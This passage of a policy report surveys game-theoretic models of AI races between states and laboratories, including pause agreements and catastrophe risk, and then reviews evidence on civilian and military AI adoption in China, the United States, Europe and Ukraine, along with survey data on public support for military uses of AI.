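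People who say that rivalry forces states to race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, each of two countries does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing. This requires racing alone to be each country's best outcome. If both would rather hold back together than race alone, perhaps because they fear an accident, the problem becomes one of trust, and each holds back as long as it expects the other to. Models of AI races differ largely in which of these games they assume.

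### The first model of an AI race

The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams try to be first to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus *s* is highest wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

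A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and all choose the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/μ. Winning instead of losing to a safe rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* × *e*, so the cut gains the team *d* × *s* × *e* ÷ μ. It costs the team *d* in the one case in *n* in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

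s = μ ÷ (n × e)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose *s* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Four teams choose 0.25, which raises the chance to 75 per cent. If enmity falls by half, two teams choose full safety. They also do so with enmity still full if μ rises to 2, because skill then matters more than taking risks.

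The race is more dangerous when all teams can see each other's capability. The leader then sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. When the lead is only 0.05, the chance is 95 per cent. In this model, a treaty that made both sides reveal their progress without limiting their speed could make disaster more likely.

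### Two states that can race or pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice that resembles the policy debate. Two states either race to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all economically relevant work, or pause to make it safe. The paper is a preprint that has not passed peer review. Its model has five variables:

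- **The capability gap (Δ)** is the leader's advantage in compute, research and wealth. It is 0 when the states are equal.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** measures how easily the weaker state could win anyway.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C)** falls on both states, whoever built it. A safe win is worth 1, so C = 3 means that losing control would be three times as bad as a safe win is good.
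- **The safety level (s)** is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racing state that wins therefore causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time.

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where exp(x) is 2.718 to the power x. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ. Each state's expected payoff has two parts. The first is its chance of winning multiplied by s − (1 − s)C, using its own safety level. The second is its chance of losing multiplied by s(1 − W) − (1 − s)C, using the rival's safety level.

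### A worked case

In this example, the gap and the uncertainty are both 0.1 and the winner takes everything. When both states pause, the leader's odds are 2.72 to 1, a 73 per cent chance of winning. B is 1.5, so racing alone multiplies a state's odds by 4.48. The leader's chance rises to 92 per cent if only it races and falls to 38 per cent if only the laggard does. If both race, the advantage cancels out and the leader's chance is again 73 per cent.

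Suppose the laggard pauses. Pausing is then worth 0.73 to the leader, while racing is worth 0.92 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two are equal when C is 0.39, so the leader stops racing above that cost. The same comparison for the other situations gives four thresholds:

- The leader pauses beside a pausing laggard if C is at least W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1, which is 0.39.
- The leader pauses even though the laggard races if C is at least sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1, which is 4.31.
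- The laggard's thresholds use P in place of 1 − P. It pauses beside a pausing leader at 2.79 and against a racing leader at 13.42.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | Races whatever the laggard does | Races whatever the leader does | Both race |
| 0.39 to 2.79 | Does what the laggard does | Races whatever the leader does | Both race |
| 2.79 to 4.31 | Does what the laggard does | Does what the leader does | Both race or both pause |
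| 4.31 to 13.42 | Pauses whatever the laggard does | Does what the leader does | Both pause |
| Above 13.42 | Pauses whatever the laggard does | Pauses whatever the leader does | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the result "Preemption" when both states must race, "Trust" when either outcome can last, and "Safe Harmony" when both pause. The laggard is the obstacle to a pause. At costs between 0.39 and 2.79, the leader would stop if the laggard did, but the laggard has more to gain from speed.

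In their fourth outcome, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to exploit its caution. With these settings, this requires a gap above about 0.13. At a gap of 0.3, the leader pauses even if C is 0, because it still wins 82 per cent of the time against a racing laggard. The laggard races unless C exceeds 3.93.

A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If W falls to 0.7 in the worked case, a mutual pause can last once C reaches 1.65 instead of 2.79. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers that threshold to 1.19, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. A pause is harder if both governments believe racing is less dangerous. If they put the risk at 1 per cent instead of 15 per cent, the laggard stops only when C reaches about 6, even though such a race also adds much less speed in the model.

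The formula makes a moratorium look more attractive than it may be in practice, because it assumes that somebody always wins, and wins with perfect safety if both states pause. "Pause" therefore means careful development that ends in a safe superintelligence, not a ban. If a pause meant that nobody ever built superintelligence, a state would be tempted to break it, however far ahead or behind it was, unless C exceeded 5.67 (0.85 divided by 0.15).

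Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and a 2025 poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the paper's authors. Leaders also don't necessarily share the public's worry, and Trump's 2025 decision to revoke Biden's order on safety reporting suggests that his government did not.

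### Why a shared disaster may not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the size of a possible catastrophe does not affect when two rivals deploy AGI.

Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, p the chance that it is safe, D the loss to each country from a disaster, and S the share of V that goes to the country that deploys second. The country that deploys first expects a payoff of p(1 − S)V − (1 − p)D − I, and the other expects pSV − (1 − p)D. Deploying first is better when V exceeds I ÷ [(1 − 2S)p], whatever the size of D, because (1 − p)D appears in both payoffs and cancels out.

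Suppose that I is 1, p is one-half, D is 10 and the winner takes everything. Each country will deploy once V exceeds 2, but going first has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 12. Between 2 and 12, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If D doubles to 20, the upper end rises to 22 while the lower end stays at 2, so a worse disaster widens the range in which countries act against their own interests.

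The problem gets worse when a country trusts its own caution more than its rival's. If a country with these figures thinks its own AGI would be safe 55 per cent of the time and the rival's only 50 per cent, it deploys once V exceeds 0.9. Both countries can believe they are the safer one, so two governments that fear a catastrophe may hurry more than two that don't fear one.

Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about what waiting achieves. In Tan's model, if the second country waits, the first still deploys an equally dangerous AGI, so waiting protects nobody. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states lower the risk when they pause. Tan compares his work with an earlier model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, in which stable cooperation becomes possible if the harm from an uncontrolled AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He says their model describes the choice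 before a race begins, while his describes the choice once it is under way. In his formula, p rises with time spent on safety research, so both countries would benefit if both waited, but the comparison that triggers deployment leaves out that option.

Tan proposes two remedies. A country or company could post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification, or the winner could promise the loser a share of the prize. With I = 1, p = one-half and D = 10, a deposit of 20 or a prize share of 45 per cent would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both countries together. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin. A prize share is more practical but depends on the loser trusting the winner to keep the promise.

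### What changes if players can respond

A player who chooses only once cannot punish a rival for cheating. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, so each can respond to what the other does. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms can develop AI. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once their best AI goes beyond what safety research can handle. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

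The result depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *a* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *b* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(a − b), firms cannot pace themselves permanently. If it is above (1 − g)a, pacing can last, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two values, either pacing or racing can last.

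With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Suppose the rate of disaster is 0.9 whenever the firms outrun safety research, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. Pacing together is then worth 0.40 to each firm and racing together 0.345, so both prefer pacing together. But a firm whose rival always races does better to race too. Both keep pacing if each threatens to race for good once the other stops pacing.

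Secrecy weakens the threat. A firm that can hide its internal models gains a lead before its rival notices, and keeps it after the rival speeds up. In the example, pacing survives a detection delay of up to about 0.6 of the model's time units, which do not correspond to months or years. Greater openness therefore helps here, but it does harm in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Their teams choose only once, so they can use what they learn about a rival to decide how many corners to cut, but not to enforce an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 would do this only if rivals learned what they found.

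### Three laboratories instead of two states

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three American companies, each developing AI from the point at which it automates machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its compute among serving customers, safety research and research on stronger models. Compute doubles every six months regardless of their choices. A catastrophe at one company ruins all three, but reaching the end point earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize.

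Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts it. A common rule that sets one research share for everybody should accept the month if it cuts the accumulated hazard by at least 0.25 per cent, which is the monthly rate at which the laboratories discount the future. A racing laboratory demands

N × r + k × (N − 1) × q

N is the number of laboratories, r the discount rate, k the sensitivity of the prize to early arrival and q the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, k = 7.5 per cent and q = 0.5, the laboratory demands a cut of 8.25 per cent, 33 times as much. The first term includes N because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The second term is the gain from taking the prize from rivals.

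| Case | Compute spent on stronger models | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Compute grows almost 3,000-fold over 69 months, so even a share of 0.06 per cent, which sounds like a complete stop, ends up larger than all the compute the laboratory had at the start. This growth depends on investors paying for ever more chips while research barely moves, which is doubtful.

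Adding laboratories speeds up the race because each newcomer is another rival to take the prize from, and because each laboratory then takes into account a smaller share of the common danger. Gan assumes that newcomers bring their own compute and that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead adds its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in his calculations.

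The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose k so that three racing laboratories would spend half their compute on stronger models, and he describes the numbers as illustrative. The model itself produces the gap between 18 and 69 months and the direction of each effect. When he sets the risk of a race at 25 per cent instead of 75, the racing laboratory demands only about seven times as much as the common rule, and the rule lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent.

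### Audits without a speed limit

Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Each laboratory still chooses how much compute to use for stronger models and gains as much as before from arriving early, so the accord does not slow the race.

The audits could still reduce the danger by making laboratories do more safety research. If every laboratory raised its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, racing laboratories would respond by raising the share they use for stronger models from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. With the same safety research and a common speed rule, the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent. The model does not represent how well audits work, and a good audit might stop a dangerous release, an effect that a fixed share of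 compute cannot capture.

Restraint by one company achieves little more. If one of the three cut its research to 0.06 per cent, the others would slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk would fall to 57 per cent. If every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But foreign rivals, which this model leaves out, would also get the findings.

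### A pause that gets harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign rival that is six months behind the leading country. At first the laggard gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the laggard has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A national slowdown therefore still weakens the leader's position, but by less than the size of the lead suggests.

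Domestic safety rules can increase global risk. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's own chance of catastrophe, but in Gan's calculations it raises the global chance if the laggard keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader late in the process, when AI is very capable and the laggard can catch up. Requirements to reserve compute for other uses spread the delay more evenly.

If both countries pause, each still has a reason to advance in secret. They can keep to the agreement voluntarily as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. That cost rises during the pause because chips keep accumulating. A country that starts cheating in the second year has far more compute than one that starts in the first month, so it reaches the frozen frontier sooner and leaves the other side less time to respond.

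In the example, cooperation is worthwhile only if the leader has at least 6.89 months to respond to a secret advance. The leader has 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.74 by month 24, and the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Matching commitments to safety research, if inspectors can verify them, extend the period to 25.5 months. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, nearly twice as long as the longest of these periods.

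A closer rival makes agreement harder. A laggard with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures depend on assumed values for what each country gains and loses. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, so an agreement that could benefit both sides might never begin.

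### One, two, many and corporate players

The hegemonic account resembles a game with one serious player. In Gan's formula, a single laboratory accepts the same delays that a common rule would set, because it has no rival to take the prize from and bears all the danger itself. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a leader pauses on its own if it is far enough ahead. Both results support the idea that a secure leader can be cautious. But the hegemonic account tends to overlook a danger in the "Subversion" outcome, where the world's least careful state may be the challenger, because it has the most to gain from taking risks.

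Most of the models have two players, which suits the bipolar order that Vashistha and Segal describe in AI. In these models, whether two states race or hold back depends on how much they fear a loss of control, how much the winner gains and whether each can see what the other is doing. The one firm result is that parity is dangerous, because a nearly equal rival has more to gain from cutting corners and leaves less time to react if it cheats.

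In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula, safety (*s*) falls as the number of players (*n*) rises, and the multipolar account has many players. Roussel and colleagues expect the same in their model but did not extend it to more than two states. Neither result is a forecast about middle powers such as Kazakhstan, which are buying AI and have no chance of winning a race to superintelligence.

Companies fit the neo-feudal account. A government can impose a common rule on the companies in its territory, but no authority can impose one on governments, and this difference matters more than the number of companies. If Washington can enforce such a rule, the law can restrain the race between companies, and the difficult problem is the race with China. If companies can defy or capture the government, even the domestic race has to be settled by bargaining. An enforceable rule would still reduce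 the American lead over China.

### What the models assume and cannot show

All these models assume that more safety means less speed. *Racing to the Precipice* subtracts safety from speed, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, taking a 15 per cent risk gives a fixed boost in speed. The third link in the claim about rivalry, the belief that rules slow deployment, makes the same assumption, so the models cannot test that link. A model that assumed a large trade-off would have wrongly predicted that the fictional state of Norland would scrap its two-month safety test.

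They also concern a prize that goes to whoever arrives first. That may describe superintelligence, but a hospital that adopts software for reading scans a year after a foreign hospital loses nothing permanently. The case for racing weakens as W falls, and W is probably low for most uses of AI.

Competition may not be the main reason laboratories hurry. In Gan's model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the laboratories would spend more than half their compute on stronger models even without a prize for arriving first. They would hurry because they want the benefits sooner and because each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for catastrophe, though Gan thinks the chance in a fast race should be higher than in general forecasts.

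The two-state models treat each government as one person with steady preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president also has to win elections, which can favour short-term choices that harm the country later. Their model leaves out lobbying by AI companies. A model can show that racing would be rational for a state with certain beliefs, but learning what a particular government believed requires evidence about that government.

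Observing a race also doesn't show which model is correct. Two countries might race because they think the danger is small, because neither trusts the other, or because a shared disaster cancels out of their calculations. The models' predictions differ most on what happens after a serious accident. Roussel and colleagues' thresholds predict more restraint if the accident makes governments fear a loss of control more. Tan predicts that an accident short of ruin will not slow a winner-take-all race. The accidents that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some work in 2026 were far smaller than the disasters in the models, so they test both predictions only weakly.

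## How to check whether rivalry speeds up AI adoption by economies and armed forces

Checking whether anyone has hurried means looking at the record of adoption, which is clearer if civil and military adoption are kept apart because the buyers face different pressures. An army buying software to guide drones may have an enemy a few kilometres away, whereas a bank buying software to read loan applications answers to its shareholders.

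### Ding's case for spreading a technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that great powers rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, not by inventing it first. Such a technology, like electricity or the computer, has uses in most industries, keeps improving and makes other inventions possible. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), AI meets all three conditions, and its largest effects may come from the inventions it makes possible.

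In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, as summarized by the Elliott School, Ding asks why some states were better than others at adopting new technology at scale. He attributes the difference to institutions, especially those that train large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers, spread machine tools across its industries and became the richer power. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but American firms used computers more widely.

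An example shows why a head start may matter little. Suppose Country A starts using a tool one year before Country B, and each year another 2 per cent of A's firms take it up, compared with 5 per cent of B's. Ten years after A started, 20 per cent of A's firms use the tool and 45 per cent of B's. A rule that delayed B's start by three more months would lower its take-up by 1.25 percentage points, while a rule that cut its yearly rate from 5 per cent to 4 would lower it by 9 points. If Ding is right, a safety test before a model's release reduces a country's take-up only slightly, while rules that make every hospital and factory hesitate could reduce it a lot.

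The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) distinguishes a state's ability to produce new inventions (innovation capacity) from its ability to spread them (diffusion capacity). Ding's *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024) argues that estimates of China's rise give too much weight to inventions. He thinks the United States is better placed in AI because its computer scientists work in more parts of the economy. When West says that China leads in spreading AI, she means the use of Chinese models abroad, whereas Ding means use at home, and a country can export models that its own factories barely use.

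Ding still ranked implementation above invention in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race* (December 2025). But in testimony to a Senate committee, Ding (2023) said that his argument concerned economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. He also accepts that forecasts about AI are speculative. If AI soon speeds up its own development, the slow spread of electricity may be a poor guide.

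### China's "AI Plus" programme

China's government has adopted something close to Ding's advice. In August 2025 the State Council (2025), the country's cabinet, told every province and ministry to promote AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The programme, called "AI Plus", runs to 2035.

The guideline calls for new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). These targets are vague, because a terminal can be a phone, a computer or a car. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, people replacing their old phones could go much of the way to meeting the targets without any firm changing how it works.

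*Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a follow-up plan translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more concrete. It calls for three to five general-purpose AI models in deep use across manufacturing and 1,000 exemplary companies for others to learn from. It also calls for better safety and security governance, so the planners evidently don't regard adoption and rules as opposites, but this doesn't show that officials will enforce the rules.

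### AI in the American government

The United States has set deadlines for its agencies rather than percentage targets. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 to speed up federal use of AI. Agencies had 180 days to publish a strategy for removing obstacles. The administration also kept some safety duties. Agencies had a year to apply minimum safeguards, including testing before use and human oversight, to "high-impact" systems such as those that affect people's benefits or safety.

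Federal use of AI was already growing quickly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 571 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and the like, rose from 32 to 282. The increase came under Biden, in the year his budget office first imposed minimum safeguards. Better record-keeping may explain part of the rise, but the safeguards did not stop it.

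Using AI more does not guarantee more output. In late 2024 Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave about 1,000 staff an AI assistant from Microsoft. They reported saving time, but the department's evaluators found no evidence that this had raised productivity. A government could therefore buy more AI licences than its rivals without gaining much.

### How many firms use AI

Surveys of firms show steady growth from a low base. In the United States, the Census Bureau found that 3.7 per cent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 10 per cent did two years later. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the figure rose to about 18 per cent by the end of 2025. In the European Union, the statistical office Eurostat found that 8 per cent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5 per cent in 2024 and 20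 per cent in 2025. China's industry ministry reported that more than 30 per cent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) used AI.

These surveys differ in the firms they cover and in what they count as use, so their results do not allow a ranking of the three economies. They do show how far AI use in ordinary businesses fell short of the ambitions in official plans. When Census Bureau researchers asked American firms with no plans to use AI why not, most said it did not apply to their business, a reason that lighter rules or a stronger China would not remove.

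An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, blames Western caution. It argues that Western governments present AI as a risk, which leaves fragmented regulators issuing unclear guidance, while Beijing presents it as a national project, which gives institutions a clear signal. The author spoke to 25 Australian, Chinese and American professionals, some of whom described colleagues using AI informally because nobody had told them what was permitted.

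Twenty-five conversations are too few to establish a difference between China and the West, and the complaint is mostly about vague rules, so a strict but clear rule might help such workers. West similarly told GZERO that, in the European theory, clear responsibilities give companies room to operate. The European figures offer some support for this. Adoption rose by half in a year while the EU was bringing its AI law into force, although many of the law's duties did not yet apply.

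### Rivalry or ordinary economics

Rivalry does not explain the timing of China's AI Plus programme well, because no sudden change in rivalry coincided with its launch. China announced a similar programme, "Internet Plus", in 2015. Premier Li Qiang introduced the name "AI Plus" in March 2024, ten months before DeepSeek's release and about a year and a half after the first American chip controls. The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney treats the 2025 programme as a continuation of China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Foreign achievements may have prompted the 2017 plan, since a program from Google's DeepMind had just beaten the world's best players of the board game Go.

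If military threat drove civilian adoption of AI, the European states nearest to Russia should use it most. In Eurostat's 2025 figures, Denmark came first, with 42 per cent of firms using AI, and Finland, which shares a long border with Russia, had about 38 per cent. Poland, which also borders Russia and spends more of its income on defence than almost any other NATO member, had about 8 per cent. Romania, next to Ukraine, had about 5 per cent. The ranking matches wealth and digital skills far more closely than it matches exposure to military threat.

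Chinese officials give both strategic and economic reasons for adopting AI. The 2017 plan, as quoted by the Lowy Institute, links AI to "comprehensive national power, and national competitiveness" and to defence. China Daily, a state newspaper, gave lower costs, greater efficiency and higher productivity as reasons for AI Plus. In CSET's translation of the manufacturing plan, officials call for a "secure and reliable supply" of key technologies, which suggests that they fear losing foreign suppliers.

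Rivalry therefore explains what China wants to make at home better than it explains how fast Chinese factories adopt AI. Similarly, Washington's export programme and its favours to data centres respond partly to China, but a firm in Ohio buys software when it expects to save money. Talk of winning is also a poor guide to adoption. GZERO quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever masters AI will "rule the world", although Russia is not a contender.

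### Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory

Fear alone does not enable an army to use a new weapon. The army also needs money and must reorganise, a point Horowitz makes in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) and critics use against Waltz. The cost that matters in Horowitz's theory is the cost per unit, which falls if civilian industry already makes the technology.

| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
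|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Most armed forces adopt it quickly | New or small forces may adopt it before established ones |
| **High cost** | Rich states adopt it, and others look for allies or substitutes | Few states adopt it, and early adopters keep a long lead |

Aircraft carriers were costly and also required navies to change how they fought. Britain built the first ones, but the United States and Japan used them better in the Second World War, and very few countries have mastered them since. Horowitz argues that organisations adapt more easily if they define their main task broadly, experiment often and are not too old. An old and successful service has many officers whose careers depend on the existing way of fighting.

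Uses of AI fall into several of these categories. Software for sorting supply requests costs little and doesn't change the chain of command. A system that lets small units choose targets without waiting for headquarters may also be cheap, but it takes work and authority away from officers. Rivalry can increase budgets within a year, but retraining officers takes much longer. Horowitz's theory therefore predicts that a frightened government will buy AI faster than its forces learn to use it.

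Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, reached a compatible view in *Engines of Power* (2021) by studying electricity. Its military effects were broad and slow, and they favoured countries with strong civilian electrical industries. On this view, the best preparation for military AI may be a good civilian AI industry, and Ding's argument about engineers would apply there too.

### The Pentagon's hurry

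In August 2023 the US defence department announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, said it was meant to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Two years later the department had reportedly received only hundreds of systems. Rivalry had prompted the programme, but cost and organisation, the two obstacles Horowitz identifies, had slowed delivery.

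Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to such delays in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. He described military AI as a race that would be won by speed, and told the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board that could waive internal requirements not imposed by law. The department's general-purpose chatbot service, GenAI.mil, had opened a month earlier and had more than a million users by February, by the department's count.

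The memorandum includes nearly every part of the claim about rivalry, from the harm from delay to the waiving of rules. As a statement of beliefs, it is the clearest support for the claim. But the number of chatbot users is weak evidence of fighting power, since writing an email with AI requires none of the reorganisation that Horowitz had in mind.

In May 2025 Hegseth loosened checks on weapons by cutting the staff of the office that oversees their operational testing by about half. He justified this mainly as a way to remove duplication and save money, rather than to compete with China. The cut may slow the adoption of AI, because commanders need test results before they can trust a new system.

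### The dispute with Anthropic

The January memorandum also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into contracts for AI within 180 days. Anthropic, which already supplied the department, refused to accept the phrase without exceptions barring the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei said that he did not object to partly autonomous weapons, but that present models were not reliable enough for full autonomy.

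Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to comply. When it did not, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label. Anthropic sued in March. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. Its contract allowed lawful uses and referred to existing law and policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Rivalry explains some of this, since a commander who expects to fight China does not want a supplier deciding what the software may do. But Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, its limits had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of Claude, and days later *The Washington Post* reported that Claude was central to the American air campaign against Iran. Adoption had gone a long way with the limits in place, contrary to the belief that rules slow deployment.

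The surveillance exception fits the claim even less well, because watching Americans has little to do with keeping up with China. The department's stronger argument was that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to use lawful weapons, which is reasonable even for a country with no rivals.

### What the Chinese armed forces buy

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), writes about "intelligentised" warfare, which uses AI throughout sensing, planning and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper, an official policy statement, described war as moving in that direction. Elsa Kania, an American scholar who studied the PLA's writings, found that its strategists had closely followed American plans for military AI, which is the imitation that Waltz expected.

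Tenders are the closest thing to a primary record of what followed. Researchers at Georgetown counted 2,857 AI-related contracts awarded by the PLA in 2023 and 2024 to more than 1,500 organisations, many of them young private firms. In 2025, some units began asking for DeepSeek's models. But a tender proves only that a unit wanted something, and the most sensitive purchases are never made public.

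Chinese defence specialists doubt that their forces are ready. A separate Georgetown study of their journal articles found worries about scarce battlefield data, weak sensors and networks, and AI systems that commanders could not trust. These problems are more organisational than financial, which fits Horowitz's theory. They also mean that each side in this rivalry may be reacting to plans the other has not yet carried out.

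### Ukraine

Ukraine has an unusually strong reason to adopt military AI quickly. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last few hundred metres of flight. Ukrainian engineers therefore added software that keeps the drone flying towards a target after a human has chosen it. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

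The pressure on Ukraine comes from a specific Russian countermeasure. Engineers can test a fix at the front within weeks, and soldiers who see it work ask for more. The government helped by simplifying approval of new drones and removing import taxes on parts. Three of the four links in the claim hold, namely the rival's progress, the belief that speed matters and the faster deployment. On the fourth, Ukraine dropped some rules because they caused delay.

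Yet only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI guidance. Cheap drones without AI were good enough for many tasks. Both armies also got around jamming without AI, by using drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. Russia was the first to use these drones widely, and Ukraine copied them. War pushed both sides to adopt whatever worked, whether or not it used AI.

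Ukraine also kept some limits on AI. In 2023 its digital ministry planned to bring civilian AI rules closer to the European Union's and exempt defence, much as EU law does. Most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones still relied on a person to pick the target. That may change, because needing a person to watch every drone limits how many can fly. Rivalry would then put direct pressure on human control over targeting, the limit that matters most to outsiders.

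### What nine publics accept

Voters could restrain governments even if rivals did not. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey that Ipsos ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026. It covered 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses varied in whether they involved killing and in how much they left to the machine.

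| Average rating out of 7 | UK | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not lethal** | | | | |
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.39 | 5.33 | 5.19 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.08 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 5.06 | 4.91 | 5.14 |
| **Lethal** | | | | |
| Identifying targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 5.03 | 4.92 | 5.04 |
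| Suggesting attacks during combat | 4.45 | 4.93 | 4.80 | 4.93 |
| Destroying enemy units with no human intervention | 3.89 | 4.42 | 4.15 | 4.65 |

The last use was the least popular in all nine countries, but its average score fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. The question described a defensive system, and an offensive one would probably have scored lower. Support was higher overall in China and Taiwan, where the gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was also smaller.

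Jungherr and colleagues then looked for attitudes that predicted support for military AI. The strongest predictor was the belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that seven-point scale was associated with 0.45 points more support. Willingness to use military force came next, at 0.17 points. Moral opposition to letting machines kill barely predicted the overall score, but it clearly predicted lower support for the fully autonomous weapon.

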